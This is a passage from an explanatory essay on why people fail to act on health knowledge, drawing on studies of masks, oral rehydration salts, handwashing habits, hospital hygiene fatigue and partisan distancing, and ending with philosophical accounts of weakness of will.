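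In surveys, people who believe more strongly that masks work are more likely to wear them. Among the studies that Leonard and colleagues reviewed, belief in the benefits of masks had the strongest link with wearing them, a correlation of 0.51 in a sample of 596 American men. In New Zealand, people who thought surgical masks very effective had about eight times the odds of wearing a mask as people who thought them useless. Part of this link may exist because wearing a mask gives people a reason to believe that it works.

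## How do other people's behaviour and expectations override what we know?

Someone who judges a risk correctly and believes a precaution works may still not take it if nobody around her does. Suppose Petra had brought a mask to the party and found forty guests without one. She might have left it in her pocket for any of three reasons.

A guest who knows that masks reduce the spread of a disease might still go without one because nobody else is wearing one. If the others don't seem worried, she may conclude that there is little to worry about, or she may just do what everyone does. Researchers call a person's belief about what others do a descriptive norm. She might also go without a mask to avoid disapproval, because she expects the host to be offended or her friends to tease her. A belief about what others approve of is called an injunctive norm. Or she might want to show that she belongs.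 If her friends think of mask wearers as fussy people unlike themselves, going without a mask shows that she is still one of them.

She can do all this without doubting anything she teaches. In the rule from the first section, copying lowers her estimate of the danger, while teasing and exclusion add to C, the burden of being careful. Copying is often sensible, since other people may know something she doesn't. But if each of forty guests takes the others' lack of masks as a sign that the room is safe, they can reassure one another even though none of them has thought about the air.

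The wish for company seems to discourage people from taking precautions. In three studies with 654 participants, Plate and Jenkins (2022, *Anticipating Greater Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Social Life*) found that people who expected the pandemic to harm social life more than health were less willing to cut back on seeing others.

### How one person can change a whole group

Ten colleagues who share an office all know that the virus builds up in shared air, and all own a mask. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be wearing masks before that person puts one on.

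| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dora | Emil | Fay | Gus | Hana | Ivo | Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in March | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold in April | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In March nobody in the office wears a mask. Ana and Ben would each wear one if one other person did, but neither will go first. In April Ana's mother falls ill, and Ana decides to wear a mask whatever the others do. Ben sees one mask and puts his on, Cem sees two and does the same, and so on until Jo sees nine. Everyone in the office now wears a mask, although only Ana changed how many others she needed to see wearing one first.

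The sociologist Mark Granovetter described models of this kind in 1978. They show that a group's behaviour may reveal little about what its members know or want. A KAP survey would find the same knowledge in both months, and the average threshold falls only from 4.6 to 4.5. Yet a visitor in March might conclude that these people needed to be taught about viruses.

The outcome also depends on whose threshold changes. If Jo's threshold had fallen from 9 to 8 in March, the office would have stayed unmasked. If Fay's threshold in April had been 6 instead of 5, the chain would have stopped after Emil, with five people masked.

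Even with the March thresholds, everyone in the office could have kept wearing masks if they had all started out masked, because each person would have seen nine others wearing one. A week of compulsory masks might therefore have made mask-wearing permanent there. In the economic models of infection, by contrast, other people's caution makes an outing safer, which gives each person less reason to be careful. Both effects can occur in the same office.

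### When people are wrong about what others want

People can also fail to act on what they know because they misjudge what others expect. Diarrhoea kills nearly 500,000 children a year, and oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap mixture that parents dissolve in water, could save almost all of them. Most health-care providers in developing countries know this, yet nearly half of all cases go without ORS. *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) investigated why through an experiment with more than 2,000 providers in 253 towns in the Indian states of Karnataka and Bihar.

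Before the experiment, 86% of the providers said they would give ORS to a child with diarrhoea, according to *Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care* (2024), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers then sent 25 actors to the clinics and pharmacies to pose as fathers of two-year-olds with diarrhoea. When the actor expressed no preference, only 28% of providers gave or prescribed ORS. This is stronger evidence of a know-do gap than most KAP surveys provide, because the researchers saw what providers did for someone they took to be a real customer.

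The researchers tested three explanations:

- Providers may think that parents don't want ORS, which tastes bad, does not visibly stop the diarrhoea and may not seem like real medicine. The researchers randomly varied whether the father asked for ORS, asked for antibiotics or had no preference.
- Providers may want the profit from other drugs, since antibiotics earn them nearly twice as much. Some fathers with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from the sale.
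- Providers may have run out of ORS. The researchers gave a six-week supply to all the providers in half of the towns, chosen at random.

| Barrier | What the researchers changed | Effect on the share giving ORS | Share of underprescribing explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that patients don't want ORS | Father asked for ORS | +27 points, from 28% to 55% | 42% |
| Empty shelves | Free six-week supply | +7 points | 6% |
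| Profit on other drugs | Father would buy elsewhere | None on average | 5% |

Some effects were larger than the averages. The free supply raised the share by 17 percentage points at clinics that sell medicine themselves, and removing the profit raised it by 9 points at pharmacies.

Providers believed that only 18% of their patients wanted oral rehydration salts (ORS), but in household surveys about half of parents preferred ORS, more than chose any other treatment. A provider who knows that ORS is best can therefore sell an antibiotic to a father who would rather have had ORS, because neither mentions it.

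The providers' belief may have had some basis. *Treatment of diarrhea in young children* (Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley, 2013) reports a 2012 survey in which 62% of Indian caregivers ranked antibiotics as the strongest medicine for diarrhoea and only 23% ranked ORS first. Parents can prefer a medicine they don't consider the strongest, but a provider who often heard praise for antibiotics could easily miss that.

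The 42% figure depends on the assumption that the father's request worked by correcting the provider's belief. The request may also have worked as a reminder, or made him seem like a well-informed customer who would notice poor treatment. The 5% for profit may be too low, because when a father buys his medicine elsewhere, the provider loses the profit on that sale but may still fear losing the family's business. Providers may therefore want to please patients partly for business reasons.

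Even when the father asked for ORS, 45% of providers did not give it. The three barriers together explain 53% of underprescribing, so nearly half has some other cause.

### Getting villages to wear masks

Everyone in a market can see who is wearing a mask, so masks are a good test of whether people respond to those around them. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. In a phone survey in April 2020, more than 80% of Bangladeshi respondents had said they wore a mask. The government made masks compulsory in late May, but in June observers saw only 26% of people wearing one.

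In half of the villages, households got free masks and information about why they mattered. Promoters stopped people without masks in markets, mosques and other public places and reminded them to wear one. Local leaders encouraged people to wear masks and wore them in public. Observers saw 42.3% of people wearing a mask properly in these villages, compared with 13.3% in the others.

In randomly chosen villages or households, the researchers also added text messages twice a week, a spoken promise to wear a mask, public signs of commitment, rewards for the village, or messages about protecting others as well as oneself. None made a clear difference. Rewards also failed in the Californian booster trial, where offering $25 with a reminder worked no better than the reminder alone.

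The promoters seem to have been the most important part. An early pilot that had everything except them produced a much smaller increase than a second pilot a week later and the full trial, which both included them. The researchers attribute 19.2 percentage points of the increase, about two-thirds of it, to the promoters. The estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5 to 33 points, and assumes that nothing else changed between the pilots and the trial. Most of the policy-makers and public health experts the researchers polled had expected texts, promises and rewards to work and promoters to add nothing.

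A promoter who stops a man in the market may remind him to wear his mask, embarrass him or show him that his neighbours care. The trial cannot separate these effects, but text messages would also have reminded him, and they made no difference. This suggests that what mattered was the presence of another person.

A norm can prevent people from taking one precaution without preventing them from taking another. The package raised the share of people keeping their distance from 24.1% to 29.2% overall, but the observers saw no distancing in any mosque, with or without the package. The researchers attributed this to the custom of standing shoulder to shoulder in prayer. Yet mask wearing rose more in mosques than anywhere else, by 37 percentage points, probably partly because promoters were present at Friday prayers.

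If mask wearing spread as it did in Ana's office, villagers should have kept it up after the promoters left. They did for the first two weeks, but three to four months later the difference from the comparison villages had shrunk from about 29 percentage points to 10. People may have stopped for reasons unrelated to norms, such as losing their masks or thinking the danger had passed.

*Mask up! Testing strategies to increase mask usage in Kenya* (Egger, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller trial in 72 villages in Ugunja, where Jakubowski and colleagues had seen that far fewer people wore masks than said they did. Community health workers gave some villages free masks and lessons on using them, and others only the lessons. In half of the villages, the researchers also recruited role models, people whom other villagers trusted on health matters. The role models wore masks in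 public and could earn a small reward for persuading others to wear them.

Together, the free masks and lessons raised correct mask wearing by 3.1 percentage points, from 6.8%. This was a tenth of the gain in Bangladesh. Egger and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour may take a more intensive programme. In their early results, the free masks stood out. J-PAL's *Mask Up! Testing strategies to increase mask use in Kenya* reports that the role models changed attitudes to masks, but does not report that they got more people to wear them. It lists the full results as forthcoming.

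### Do people copy their friends or choose similar ones?

Approval and behaviour also diverged in *Social influence matters* (Tunçgenç, El Zein and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 6,675 people in 115 countries in April and May 2020. Participants named the people they would turn to for comfort or advice, usually about four. They then rated how closely they, this circle, their country and the world were following distancing advice, and how wrong each thought it was not to follow it.

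The table shows how strongly each rating is linked to participants' own distancing. One statistical model covers what others do, and another covers what they approve of. A figure of 0.38 means that if two people differ only in how they rate their close circle, and one rates it higher by the typical spread of answers, that person's own distancing is higher by 0.38 of its typical spread.

| | What they do | What they approve of |
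|---|---|---|
| Close circle | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| People in the same country | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| People around the world | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Participant's own approval, for comparison | 0.31 | 0.36 |

How friends and family behaved predicted people's distancing slightly better than whether people thought distancing was right. Friends' approval of distancing hardly mattered. The behaviour of fellow citizens mattered only to people who felt completely at one with their country. Copying others seems to matter much more than fear of disapproval.

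However, these figures do not show that people copied one another. Tunçgenç and colleagues acknowledge that people may have guessed their friends' behaviour from their own, but think this is unlikely to be the main explanation. The sample was also mostly educated young women, recruited partly through universities and social media.

A further problem affects almost every survey of norms. People tend to make friends with people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Suppose that half of a town is careful and keeps its distance 80% of the time, that the other half does so 20% of the time, and that nobody influences anybody. If four-fifths of each person's friends are of their own kind, the friends of careful people keep their distance

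0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of the time

and the friends of careless people do so only 32% of the time. A survey would find a strong link between people's distancing and their friends'. But a campaign that persuaded some of them to be careful would have no effect on the others. Friends also tend to share a city, an outbreak and often a workplace, any of which could make them behave alike.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what people see others do. In the review by Albarracín and colleagues, programmes that targeted what others do also worked better than those that targeted what others approve of. The difference was smaller than in the survey, so disapproval probably matters more than the 0.05 suggests.

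Researchers can also avoid this problem by measuring how easily someone is influenced, without asking about their friends. For *Mental health and socio-cognitive predictors of adherence to COVID-19 social distancing rules*, researchers asked adolescents in England to rate behaviours such as giving money to charity. They then showed them an "average" rating, supposedly from other 11- to 16-year-olds but in fact chosen at random by a computer. Adolescents who shifted further towards less generous ratings were less likely to have followed distancing rules, but those who shifted towards more generous ratings were hardly more likely to have followed them. The researchers suggest that young people had more chances to be persuaded to break the rules, for example by an invitation to a large party, than to follow them. The link is still only a correlation, but the tendency of similar people to become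 friends could not easily explain it.

### Politics and precautions

Precautions can also become a mark of political loyalty. In the United States, *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020) used location data from 15 million phones a day. Between March and May 2020, counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Party was more strongly linked to distancing than local cases, population density or income. The gap grew over time and persisted under stay-at-home orders, which Gollwitzer and colleagues had not expected. In a review of the same title, reviewers at Johns Hopkins University advised caution because both partisanship and distancing are hard to measure.

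Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, followed more than 35 million phones for a year and adjusted for local deaths, density and state policies. They found no partisan gap in February 2020, but from March onwards the share of phones leaving home each day was about 4.5 percentage points lower in the most Democratic counties than in the most Republican ones. (One sentence in the paper reverses this.) The gap was two-thirds the size of the national fall in outings between February and the summer, and most of it came from non-work trips.

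Location data cannot show whether Republicans knew the same facts as Democrats but acted differently. Surveys suggest that the two groups also saw the danger differently. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) found partisan gaps in reported distancing and in beliefs about personal risk and the future severity of the pandemic. *Prevention is political* reports the same pattern in a nationally representative sample.

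The belief gaps look too small to explain the gaps in conduct, though. In 13,334 survey responses collected by Fan and colleagues, Democrats rated their chance of serious illness if infected 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than Republicans did. Across all respondents, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a 2.9 to 8.5 point higher chance of staying away from friends. Even taking the top of both ranges, this belief would account for

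0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7 points

Among people at high risk from the disease, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to stay away from friends. Differences in other beliefs, such as how likely infection is or whether distancing works, would explain some of this gap. Imprecise survey answers also make the link between belief and behaviour look weaker than it is. Even so, at least part of the gap probably arose because Democrats and Republicans with similar beliefs acted differently.

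Some of this may have been a response to the government rather than the virus. Barbalat and Franck (2022) found in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* that people in Republican areas moved about more than people elsewhere when rules became stricter, but less when deaths rose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans did not know or care that the virus was dangerous.

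It is harder to establish whether people were signalling their party. Some may have given survey answers that matched their party rather than their behaviour, but phones record where people actually go. Wearing a mask is also a much more visible signal than spending an evening at home. The partisan gap in mask wearing had shrunk greatly by February 2021, when most businesses and local governments required masks indoors. Masks no longer signal party when everyone has to wear them, which could explain the change, but the requirement itself may have been enough to change behaviour.

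### Why partisans came to believe different things

One explanation is politically motivated reasoning, in which people accept or reject evidence to protect the position of their political group. It differs from confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence that fits what they already believe, whatever their group thinks. The two are easy to confuse because most people's beliefs match their group's.

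Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with 1,500 Americans shortly before the 2020 election. Each participant read a table of results from a made-up study, on a topic such as masks, lockdowns or vaccines, and judged what it showed. The tables were easy to misread. For example, suppose 200 of 250 people with masks stayed well, compared with 90 of 100 without. The larger number makes masks look good, but the rates are 80% and 90%, so the people with masks did worse. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a version with the opposite result. If people reasoned to protect their party, Republicans should have done better than Democrats on tables in which masks failed, and worse on those in which masks worked.

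Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every table. Better numerical skills did not make people more partisan. Participants seemed to rely on what they already believed. For example, 86% concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, although half of them had a table showing the reverse. The study could have missed small partisan differences, because only about 110 Democrats and Republicans combined saw each version of a COVID-19 table.

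If partisans read the same numbers in the same way, their beliefs may have diverged because they saw different numbers. Fan and colleagues found that the partisan gaps in beliefs and precautions were small, and often not statistically significant, among people who followed news from both sides. The gaps were large among people who followed news from only one side, and just as persistent among those at high risk, who had the most to gain from accurate information. Making a loyal viewer of one channel watch another might not close the gap, however, because people who choose to follow both sides may have been less partisan to begin with.

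## How do habit and fatigue come between intention and action?

People may know the facts, judge the risk correctly and have careful friends, yet still act out of habit. Suppose that early in the pandemic a teacher named Petra decides to stop shaking hands and touching her face. The next morning a parent offers his hand, and she shakes it before she remembers her decision. She may have done so partly out of politeness, since refusing a hand can offend. But politeness doesn't explain why, an hour later, she rests her chin on her palm while marking tests.

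Psychologists call a behaviour a habit when a familiar situation triggers it automatically, with little thought about its results. Habit can break the last link in the chain from the first section, the one between intention and action.

### Why a new fact does not remove an old habit

A habit forms when a person repeats an act in the same setting and something pleasant soon follows. After enough repetition, the setting alone triggers the act. For a handshake, the cue is an outstretched hand and the reward is a friendly greeting. For face touching, the cue may be an itch or a dull task, and the reward is relief within a second.

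Learning that hands carry viruses changes Petra's answer to whether she should shake hands, but when someone holds out a hand, she starts to shake it before she considers the question. The reward still comes just as quickly, and any infection still comes too late to discourage her. To replace the habit, she has to notice the cue and stop herself each time until another greeting becomes automatic.

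*The Intention–Behavior Gap*, a research review by Sheeran and Webb (2016), reports that practice can first help people carry out their intentions and later make those intentions less important. People who have done something a few times have steadier intentions, which predict their behaviour better. Once they have done it very often, they respond to cues, and their intentions predict their behaviour less well.

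Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, describe habits with a formula adapted from economic models of addiction. In a simplified version for washing hands before dinner,

habit tonight = γ × habit last night + 1 if she washed last night

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the habit that carries over from one evening to the next. She washes when the habit outweighs the bother of washing.

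Suppose that γ is 0.95 and the bother of washing is 10. Someone who has never washed before dinner has a habit of 0 and does not start. If a reward gets her to wash every evening, her habit passes 10 after 14 evenings, and she would then carry on without the reward. Missing a week at that point would cut her habit to about 7, and she would stop. After 60 evenings it would be about 19, and missing a week would cut it only to about 13, so she would carry on.

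The formula also shows why a fact can fail to change an old habit. With the same γ, years of daily handshakes bring the habit's strength close to its maximum of 20. If learning about viruses adds 5 to the drawbacks of shaking hands, the habit still easily outweighs them.

### Soap in West Bengal

Hussam and colleagues tested these ideas in 105 villages in West Bengal, among 2,943 households with young children. Without prompting, 79% of mothers said that soap removes germs, and 99.8% of households had some at home. Yet only 14% said they used it before eating. When asked why they did not use soap, 57% of households answered, unprompted, "I do not have the habit."

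The researchers gave randomly chosen households a liquid soap dispenser and fixed it to the wall near the place where the family ate or kept its water. A hidden sensor recorded the time of every push. The evening meal was meant to become the cue for washing, and the researchers supplied rewards:

- Some households received a ticket for each day on which they used the dispenser around dinnertime. They could exchange tickets for household goods and children's prizes. Surveyors visited every two weeks with the tickets and marked the family's results on a calendar.
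- Others received the calendar reports without tickets, starting two months after they got the dispenser.
- The rest received only the dispenser and soap. The researchers told them that nobody was tracking their use, which was untrue. Ethics boards had approved the deception.

Households with tickets washed at dinnertime 62% of the time, compared with 36% for households with only the dispenser, according to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), a summary of the published study. These figures probably overstate how many people washed, because a day counted if one family member pushed the dispenser once.

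The promise of tickets did little to raise handwashing until the first ones arrived, about a month after the dispensers. Washing then jumped after each visit and fell back, by less each time, until it settled at a high level. Hussam and colleagues suggest that the visits worked as reminders, which families needed less as the habit grew. The calendar reports alone raised washing by 7 to 8 percentage points. Offering three tickets a day instead of one added at most about 5 points, and that extra gain soon disappeared when the tickets stopped.

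The tickets ended after four months. In the following month, households that had received them still washed 22.5 percentage points more often than those with only a dispenser, and 12 points more often over the next two months. The difference later disappeared, but when winter returned, the former ticket households washed nearly twice as often as the others.

The simple formula cannot explain that return, because a habit that has faded to nothing does not grow back by itself. The dispensers had first arrived in winter, the peak season for respiratory infections, so cues such as cold weather or coughing children may have brought the routine back. Some families may also have hoped that the tickets would return with the season.

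Families might have kept washing because they saw their children's health improve, which would be learning instead of habit. The researchers found that households with larger health gains were no more likely to keep washing, but this is a weak check because a family can hardly tell whether soap or luck kept a child well. Mothers in households with dispensers reported about 15% fewer days of respiratory symptoms than mothers in households without them. Among households with dispensers, those with tickets washed far more often than those without, but their health gains were similar.

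### Can people plan their own habits?

Economists who study "rational addiction" assume that people foresee how their habits will develop. Someone who knows that washing today makes washing easier next month has a reason to practise before the rewards begin. In the example above, ten evenings of practice would cut the net bother of washing from 10 to about 2.

To test this, Hussam and colleagues told randomly chosen households that the calendar reports would begin on a set date about eight weeks later. Other households with the same dispenser expected no change. If people ignored how habits form, the news should not have changed their behavior until that date.

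The households that expected reports washed their hands 5.2 percentage points more often while they waited. In the last three weeks the difference was 8 points, or 39%. *Rational Habit Formation* (2022) concludes that people are rational about forming this habit. Families who learned in advance that their tickets would triple did not wash more beforehand. The article interprets this as consistent with the theory, because tripling the tickets changed behaviour so little that families had hardly anything to prepare for.

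There are reasons to doubt this reading. Surveyors had written the starting date on a sticker on the dispenser and circled it in red on the calendar, so these families saw a reminder every time they passed the soap. Their washing jumped on days when surveyors visited and then fell back almost as sharply, which looks more like a response to reminders than steady practice. Waiting for the reports also had about as large an effect as receiving them, which would make sense if some families thought the tracking had already begun.

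Hussam and colleagues reply that they explained the schedule repeatedly, including in a video followed by questions. They add that visits reminded every household about washing, but those expecting reports still washed more. However, a sticker stays on the wall after a visit ends. The early practice did not clearly build a stronger habit either. During the months of reports, the households warned about them washed 3.1 points more often than households that had received no warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

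If the researchers are right, people can do the reasoning weeks before they need to act. A mother decides which act to repeat and hangs the soap where the family will see it, and the evening meal then prompts her even when she is too busy to think about germs. Petra's handshake shows the drawback, because she formed the habit for good reasons and kept it after those reasons had changed. Habit helps people act on what they knew when they formed it, but it gets in the way when they learn something new.

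### Tired staff in 35 hospitals

Hospital staff should clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 13.7 million such occasions, involving 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals. About two-thirds of the caregivers were nurses and 4% were doctors. They wore badges that units on the soap and gel dispensers could read, so the system recorded whether they cleaned their hands each time.

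Hospital staff cleaned their hands on 42.6% of occasions in the first hour of a shift and 34.8% in the last hour of a typical 12-hour shift, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Hospital workers wash their hands less frequently as their shifts progress*. The average fall, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.7 percentage points. Neither the time of day nor differences between caregivers explained it.

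Ignorance does not explain this decline well. The staff knew the guidelines and knew that the system was monitoring them, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*. Even staff who understood infection poorly would have known about as much at the end of a shift as at the beginning.

Fatigue fits the pattern better. Hand-cleaning rates fell faster during busier shifts and among staff who had worked more hours in the previous week. Rates were also higher after longer breaks between shifts, but the average benefit was tiny. An extra 12 hours off raised the odds of hand cleaning by 1.3%, which would lift a rate of 40% to about 40.3%.

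The researchers propose that self-control tires with use, as a muscle does. Sheeran and Webb note that psychologists disagree about how large this effect is and how to interpret it. Dai also suggests that tired people concentrate on their main task and neglect secondary ones. A nurse who rushes to a patient in pain without stopping for gel may be putting the patient first, and the researchers could not distinguish this from a lapse of self-control using the sensors.

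Other studies disagree about how much a heavy workload matters:

- *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* examined 42,349 occasions in intensive care units. It reports that compliance held steady until staff faced about 30 occasions an hour and then fell.
- *Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates* covers 58 units in ten North American hospitals. Hand cleaning was at its lowest, 38.2%, at 5 p.m., although the busiest hour was 10 a.m. That suggests that tiredness matters as well as the number of tasks.
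- Scheithauer, Dangel and colleagues (2013), in *Getting the unexpected*, found no association between workload and hand hygiene on a Swiss blood-disease ward, but this was only one ward.

The estimates of the harm are less convincing than the evidence of the decline. AHRQ's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary by a US government health agency, puts the harm at 600,000 extra infections a year. Knowledge at Wharton reports that raising hand cleaning by 8.7 percentage points throughout the shift could prevent up to 1.2 million. Both figures rely on a Swiss result that each extra percentage point of hand cleaning prevents 3.9 infections per 1,000 patients, so 8.7 points would prevent about 34. But only about 50 in 1,000 US hospital patients catch an infection at all, and it is hard to believe that such a modest improvement would prevent two-thirds of them.

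Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure to clean hands. Staff missed 57 of every 100 occasions in the first hour of a shift and 65 in the last. A patient's door should be an ideal cue for a habit, because nurses pass through one many times a day. But the habit may lack a reward, since clean hands bring no immediate pleasure and the gel can hurt. One nurse interviewed for *Barriers to hand hygiene compliance in intensive care units* had not used hand rub for a month because of an allergic reaction. The same study found that some staff did not appreciate how much hand washing matters, so ignorance may still play a part in some hospitals.

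Hospital campaigns can improve hygiene for a while. *Effectiveness over time of a multimodal intervention to improve compliance* reports that a programme in one intensive care unit raised compliance with most hygiene rules, but that compliance usually began to fall again after about a year.

### How far intentions carry

Nurses who skip hand gel may fully intend to use it. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, compare this meta-analysis with two later ones. The table gives the average effects as standardised differences, d.

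| Meta-analysis | Behaviour | Experiments | Effect on intentions | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | Various | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | Physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | Physical activity or healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In Webb and Sheeran's analysis, the average person in the treated groups scored higher on intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but higher on behavior than only about 64%.

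Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions, and behaviour still improved by 0.20 on average. Programmes evidently affect behaviour in other ways too, for example by making people more confident that they can act. But the experiments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, so intentions probably matter.

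Some people don't follow through because they forget. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier. The share rose to 24% when they had to divide their attention, as nurses often do.

Other people change their minds. In a study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. If Petra decides on Saturday morning to stay at home, then decides at six o'clock that she feels better and goes out, a questionnaire from that morning will show an intention she no longer had. This is different from going out against her own current judgement.

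Intentions also predict behaviour less well among poorer people, possibly because the same plan is harder for them to carry out, for example when staying at home means losing wages.

Messages that strengthen intentions may therefore do little to change behaviour, as the persuasion exercises in the Swedish vaccination trial suggested. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action* describes three trials of text messages about COVID-19 boosters, involving 314,824 people in total. Reminders raised uptake, and so did wording that presented the dose as already belonging to the recipient. Messages that had raised intentions in an online study did no better than a simple reminder.

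### If-then plans

Another approach is to help people carry out intentions they already have. In an if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, a person decides in advance what she will do in a particular situation. Petra might decide that if she wakes up with a cough, she will text the host before breakfast, instead of telling herself to be careful when she is ill.

Sheeran and Webb explain why this might work. Thinking about the "if" beforehand makes the moment easier to recognise. Linking that moment to a definite response lets her act with little further thought, much as a habit would, but without weeks of repetition. A plan can also target an unwanted habit, as in "If someone holds out a hand, I will put mine on my chest."

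A meta-analysis of 94 studies found that people with if-then plans did considerably better than people who only had the intention, with an average effect of d = 0.65. Effects on health behaviour look smaller when researchers measure it objectively. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured behaviour and 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour. Social desirability bias may explain the difference.

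Plans also help some people more than others. Breitwieser and Reinelt, in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found that plans worked on average but that results varied widely, with larger effects among younger children and children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That would make sense if plans partly replace self-control, since people with less of it would gain most.

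An if-then plan can work only if the person recognises the situation it describes. If Petra wakes with a cough and thinks it is hay fever, she may decide that her plan does not apply and go to the party.

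## Is it irrational to know and not act?

Suppose Marek wakes on Monday with a fever and a new cough. He thinks he has COVID-19, knows how it spreads, and tells his sister he will stay at home for ten days. On Wednesday evening he sees the lights of the corner shop from his kitchen window and walks over without a mask. He queues for five minutes behind two other customers and comes home with bread and chocolate. Marek is not unusual, since just over half of those who thought they had COVID-19 in the British survey by Smith and colleagues went out within ten days.

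Whether he was irrational depends on what he was thinking before he left. He may not have fully believed he was a danger to anyone, or he may have believed it and decided the trip was worth the risk. He may have gone even though he thought he ought to stay in, or he may have gone without making any judgement about it.

### Half-believing it

The oldest of these diagnoses comes from Socrates. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), he describes the common opinion that knowledge is like a slave, which pleasure, anger or fear can drag about. He argues that this is a mistake:

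1. People call some pleasures bad, such as drinking too much, only because they lead to greater pain later, such as illness or poverty.
2. Good and bad therefore come down to pleasure and pain. Someone "overcome by pleasure" has accepted a large harm in exchange for a small good.
3. Nobody would knowingly make such a bad exchange, so he must have misjudged the sizes. Pleasures that are close look larger than they are, just as nearby objects do.
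4. What he lacked was skill in measuring, which is a kind of knowledge. Being overcome by pleasure, Plato's Socrates concludes, is ignorance.

On this account, Marek knew on Monday that staying in was better, but by Wednesday he had lost sight of it. The chocolate was five minutes away, and any harm to the cashier was days away and uncertain.

The argument fits harm to oneself better than harm to others. Marek would get the chocolate and the cashier would get the fever, so Marek could measure both perfectly and still prefer the chocolate. The third step also assumes that people always choose what they see to be better, which is the point in dispute.

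The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion by analysing the word "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare held that anyone who sincerely thinks "I ought to stay in" is giving himself an order, and that sincerely accepting an order means carrying it out if he can. On this view, Marek either could not stay in or meant only that most people would say he should.

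In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel allows for states between believing and not believing. He treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways in certain circumstances. In an example he quotes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

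A person can have some of these tendencies without the others. Schwitzgebel's example is Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he needs another route, yet he drives towards the bridge the next day and again the day after. Schwitzgebel compares asking whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed to asking whether a computer is stable if it crashes only after printing. The accurate answer describes when the computer crashes and when it doesn't.

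Marek could be in the same position. He would tell a friend with his symptoms to stay at home, but he stands in the queue with no sense that he is putting anyone at risk.

### Deciding that the trip is worth it

A person who fails to act on a belief may still hold it. Schwitzgebel mentions a skater who knows that the ice is thin but doesn't warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall through. He understands the danger, and his silence shows what he wants.

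An economist would also take Marek's knowledge at face value. As in the decision rule, he compared the expected harm with the trouble of staying in, and the trouble was greater. It is not odd to choose an option you know is worse in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, although he knows the cereal is healthier.

If this explanation is right, Marek may be selfish, but he has made no mistake in reasoning. He may not be selfish either, if he had no food and nobody to bring him any.

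His broken promise to his sister is harder to explain. He learned nothing new about the virus between Monday and Wednesday, and he could have foreseen that he would get bored and run out of bread. People often make such promises because they expect to be tempted, which weakens the economist's possible reply that staying in turned out to be worse than he expected.

### Going against one's own judgement

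Aristotle discussed akrasia, or weakness of will, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He compared practical reasoning to an argument with two premises. One states something desirable, such as not infecting others, and the other states how to achieve it, such as staying at home. The conclusion is the action itself, so a person who accepts both premises and puts them together stays at home.

Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, is hard to explain. Aristotle's answer, as Donald Davidson reads it in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), is that passion prevents people from using what they know, so they know it only in the way a drunk man knows the verses he is muttering.

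Davidson thinks this describes some people but leaves out those who see clearly what they are doing. He quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagines taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner that has one for each guest. Austin does not lose control or snatch at the food, and he says people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Davidson sets out the puzzle as three claims that all seem true:

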